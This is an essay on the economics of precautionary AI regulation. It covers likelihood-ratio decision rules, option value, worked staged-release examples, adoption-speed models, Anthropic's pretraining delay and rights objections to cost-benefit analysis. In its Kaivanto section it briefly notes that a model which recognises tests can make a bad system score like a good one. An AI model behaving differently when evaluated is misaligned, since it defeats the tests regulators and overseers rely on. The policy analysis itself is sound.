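Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being bad. A good system brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, and a bad one does damage of 60 in each. Blocking a good system therefore loses 20 in benefits and allowing a bad one causes 120 in damage, so the ratio is (0.9 × 20) ÷ (0.1 × 120), or 1.5. Under Kaivanto's rule, the regulator should block the system only if its test results are at least 1.5 times as likely to come from a bad system as from a good one.

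The width of the middle range depends on how well tests tell good systems from bad, which Kaivanto measures as the gap between their average test scores, in standard deviations. At a ratio of 1.5, a regulator using a test with a gap of two should block about 79% of bad systems and 11% of good ones. With a gap of 0.2, the same rule would block fewer than 3% of bad systems, so the regulator might as well go ahead without the test. A model that recognises tests can narrow the gap, because a bad system may then score like a good one. Kaivanto adds that if people stop trusting the science altogether, each group will follow its own estimate of the losses, and some will demand a ban while others demand no restrictions.

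The regulator also has to calculate the ratio separately for each measure. An unnecessary age check does far less damage than an unnecessary ban, but age checks also prevent less harm. Kaivanto therefore thinks people must specify a precaution before they can judge whether it is justified.

Kaivanto applies the theory to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of limited size and length. These limits reduce the damage a mistake can do, which keeps the decision in the middle range while the regulator learns. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit particular applications but not general-purpose models, because nobody can list all the uses of such a model and estimate the harm they could cause. On this view, the employment service's chatbot could go through a sandbox but not the model underneath it. That seems too strict, since a regulator could still estimate the harm from a few grave dangers,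 such as help with making a pathogen, without listing every use.

### Keeping an option open

Kaivanto's basic rule covers a single decision. When people can decide again later, the reversible choice deserves extra value, which economists call option value. Arrow and Fisher illustrated this in 1974 with a piece of wilderness. Development destroys the wilderness for good, while leaving it alone allows development later if preservation turns out to be worth little. Even someone who does not mind risk should therefore require a larger expected benefit before choosing the irreversible option. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year.

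Option value does not always justify waiting, because delay also has disadvantages. Kaivanto summarises later work by Gollier and colleagues, who found that greater scientific uncertainty justifies stricter early limits only under certain assumptions, for example about people's attitudes to risk.

### A two-period example

The same invented system shows how the two losses compare. A regulator can release it to everyone now, wait one period, or release it to 10% of users. The regulator can withdraw the 10% release but cannot reverse a full release.

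Full release is worth 3 a period on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60), or 6 in total.

Waiting brings no benefit in the first period. Suppose there is a 20% chance that, before the second period, researchers learn whether the system is good. If they do, the regulator releases it only if it is good, which is worth 9 on average (0.9 × 10). If they do not, releasing it is still worth 3. Waiting is therefore worth 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3, or 4.2.

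The 10% release earns a tenth of 3, or 0.3, in the first period. If it has an 80% chance of revealing the truth, its total value is 0.3 + 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3, or 8.1. If the chance is 20%, the value falls to 4.5. The last column of the table repeats these calculations for a bad system that does damage of 85 a period.

| Choice in the first period | Chance of learning the truth | Value if the damage is 60 | Value if the damage is 85 |
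|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | Makes no difference, since nobody can reverse it | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Wait | 20% | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Release to 10% | 80% | 8.1 | 7.35 |
| Release to 10% | 20% | 4.5 | 2.25 |

When the damage is 60, knowing the truth raises the value of the second period from 3 to 9. Waiting gives up 3 for a one-in-five chance of gaining 6, which is an average gain of 1.2, so full release is better. When the damage is 85, waiting gives up only 0.5 for the same chance of gaining 8.5, which is an average gain of 1.7, so waiting is better. Waiting becomes better than full release once the damage exceeds 75.

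Partial release has an advantage only if the harm shows at small scale. With damage of 60, the 10% release is better than full release only if it has more than a 45% chance of revealing whether the system is harmful. Below that, it does little more than delay full release.

That chance also differs between harms within the same release. A small trial of the employment service's chatbot would probably expose wrong deadlines within weeks, but not emotional dependence that develops slowly or effects on the job market. A regulator therefore needs to estimate it separately for each serious harm, and a good result on one harm should not be enough to move the release to its next stage.

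Starting small also matters less if full release is reversible. If the regulator could withdraw a full release, and that release had an 80% chance of revealing whether the system is bad, it would be worth 10.8 when the damage is 60. This is more than the partial release is worth because more people get the benefits in the first period, although some of them also suffer the damage if the system is bad.

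The example assumes that a bad system does the same damage in each period. But Kolt and colleagues argue that when failures spread through connected systems, the harm from delaying a response often multiplies, while the burden of early safeguards usually only adds up. If the damage doubled from 60 to 120 in the second period after release, full release would be worth zero on average, while waiting would still be worth 4.2. In such cases, cost-benefit analysis can support precaution, though critics often use it to argue the opposite.

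### Learning by waiting

The 20% and 80% in the example are assumptions about how people learn, and economists who disagree about those assumptions give opposite advice. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In their model, a new technology makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some industries can go back to the old technology and others cannot. A school system, for instance, might be unable to remove chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

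Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology will ever cause one, so society should adopt it slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows. In an example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average if it came at all. They also assume that half of the industries using the technology could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times what an industry produces. The chance of a disaster would fall to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raised annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 if it raised growth to 3.8%.

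In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly when the possible damage exceeds the benefits. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because faster growth makes the distant future count for more, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Where the possible damage is smaller than the benefits, a technology that grows faster should spread faster.

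In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media platform could profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great damage to democracy, so the industry that ought to wait longest may move first. In the model, a government can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date.

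Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain figures like 40 to 60 years are, so the range is not suitable as a forecast or a target. The advice comes late for everyday chatbots, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. It is more useful for abilities that companies have not yet released, or for industries that have hardly begun to use AI.

### Learning by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm comes to light only if people use the system. In this model, the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of possible use that takes place, so a 10% release has a 10% chance of exposing a harmful system, and a full release is certain to expose one.

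Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", meaning that people can discover harm through tests and study without wide use. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the speed at which a regulator should allow adoption, compared with a world with no learning. An optimistic regulator is one who would approve the system on current evidence.

| | People learn by using the system | People learn in the lab |
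|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Faster | No change |
| Adoption is irreversible | Slower for an optimistic regulator, sometimes faster for a pessimistic one | Slower for an optimistic regulator, no change for a pessimistic one |

With the gains of 10 and damage of 60 from the worked example, a regulator who could learn nothing should refuse the system if the chance that it is bad exceeds one in seven, or about 14%. If a full release were certain to reveal whether the system is bad, and the regulator could reverse it, the regulator should accept a chance of up to 25%. Between 14% and 25%, the regulator expects a loss in the first period, but the knowledge gained is worth more than that loss.

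If adoption is irreversible, the same assumptions favor a partial release. With a 10% chance that the system is bad, the best first step is to release it to 75% of users, which is worth about 6.4, compared with 6 for full release. If the damage is 85, the best share falls to about 53%. Small pilots are worth little in this case because releasing the system to 10% of users provides so little information.

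Gans's link between scale and learning is too simple for many harms that arise in use. If a service has hundreds of millions of users, releasing it to a tenth of them is enough to expose a fault that occurs once in a million conversations. But even a release to half of them might not reveal harms that need nearly universal adoption. Gans usefully points out that lab learning works when the process under study stays the same outside the lab. This is roughly true of drugs and building materials, but less so when people change their behaviour in response to AI. In Gans's example, generative AI in schools might weaken students' motivation at first but later give them better personal teaching, so a short trial could detect only the harm.

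Both models leave out that developers also learn in the lab, by replaying conversations from earlier users on a new AI system. That favours waiting when the new system resembles the old one, and a small release when it can do something its predecessors could not.

### A speed limit

Regulators also know less than the companies they oversee. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxes on harm are not enough, partly because the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. They recommend that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a supervised trial. If it chooses a trial, it then uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

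Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for more than two steps and let people learn both from use and from the passage of time. Their model rests on these assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at the start. The more widely people use it, the more good or harm it does.
- A company can expand the technology but cannot shrink it again.
- Compared with society, the company gives more weight to the gains or less to the harm.
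- The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator does not know what else the company has learned.

Koh and Sanguanmoo study what they call an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps how far the company may scale up the technology, adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The company may scale up more slowly without penalty. To set the cap, the regulator uses only its own information to work out how fast it would expand the technology itself.

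Their first theorem is that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result, however the company learns and however much its interests differ from society's within those assumptions. The company is keener on the technology than society is, so if it chooses to stay below the cap, society should want that too. If the company wants to go faster, the cap stops it. The regulator therefore does not need to find out what the company knows.

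Their second theorem concerns whether companies can trust the regulator to keep its policy. A regulator may announce a policy and later find that a different one would work better, and companies that expect this may act to influence the change. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that keeps the guarantee and never gives the regulator that reason to replace it.

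Many staged releases already resemble a speed limit. A regulator could, for example, let a companion chatbot have 10,000 users in the first three months and raise the cap if a study of those users found no harm. The theorems support caps of this kind over a fixed ban or a simple tax, but only as a way to get the best worst-case result. Another policy may do better on average. The model also includes only one company, whereas in reality a company that obeys a cap may lose customers to a foreign rival that doesn't face one.

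Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to decide where the limit should be and who should set it. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models was premature because such models have not caused significant harm since then, a claim the families suing OpenAI would dispute.

### What did Anthropic's delay buy?

Waiting can also give people time to make a system safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to cover this by allowing a bad technology to become good over time. In the worked example, suppose that the regulator learns nothing while waiting, but engineers cut the chance that the system is bad from 10% to 5%. Waiting is then worth 6.5 (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60), which is more than full release. If the engineers cut the chance only to 6%, waiting would be worth 5.8 and would no longer be the better choice.

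In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei explains, in the passage StanislavKrym quotes, that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

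But competitors do not have to wait, so one company's delay may give the world much less than six extra weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls the essay announcing the delay a step in the right direction but says it does not go far enough.

Anthropic has also promised a shorter wait after training each model that advances the frontier. For 14 days, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and 60-day waits by 126. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly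 worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

These estimates depend on a model of events that have never happened, so their exact numbers deserve little confidence. They are still a good reason to doubt that one company can give the world much more time by waiting on its own. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposals would not provide that time.

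But Anthropic may have hoped to gain better security rather than time. If that security stops thieves from stealing the new model, the delay was useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive elsewhere at almost the same time. Outsiders could judge this only if Anthropic published what it had changed during the six weeks and what standard it had to meet before training began.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants companies to pause research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. In terms of the worked example, they disagree about how much waiting would reduce the chance of disaster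 and whether a rival would release the system anyway.

### Can small gains to many outweigh a grave loss to a few?

All these calculations add up everyone's gains and losses. Damage of 60 could stand for a slight nuisance to millions of people or for the deaths of a few. People who judge AI by human rights standards object that adding up gains and losses ignores who suffers. A chatbot that saves 100 million people a few minutes a week might pass a cost-benefit test even if it led several teenagers to kill themselves.

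The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped under equipment in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Most people think the staff should do so at once, however many viewers are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what the man suffers.

An economist can respond by giving grave harms more weight. Raising the damage from 60 to 85 made waiting better than full release. But with any finite weight, enough saved minutes will outweigh a death, which is what the objection denies. Kaivanto calls commitments that people refuse to trade for any benefit "protected values". Holding one amounts to giving a harm infinite weight, which Kaivanto's method cannot handle.

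Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that refusing a release affects rights too. Someone may lose a home because they couldn't get legal advice, and people can die when a medical tool is delayed. If both releasing a system and withholding it may lead to deaths, placing an infinite value on life does not determine which is better, and people still have to estimate how many deaths each choice is likely to cause.

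The reply is strong when the benefits are of the same kind as the harm, but weak when withholding a system only inconveniences people or reduces a company's profit. Many people also think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. That distinction matters more for a company than for a government, which has some duty to protect life in either case. Rights law mostly allows proportionate limits, so a regulator can weigh both sides without adding everything into one total. It could compare the worst loss any person is likely to suffer from release with the worst loss from refusal, and add up the smaller effects only if those two losses are similar.

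The objection also applies to partial release. In the worked example, a 10% release is worth 8.1 because some people run a risk from which everyone else learns. Recruiting willing adults is fairer than picking users at random, but it will reveal little about how the system might harm teenagers and people in crisis.
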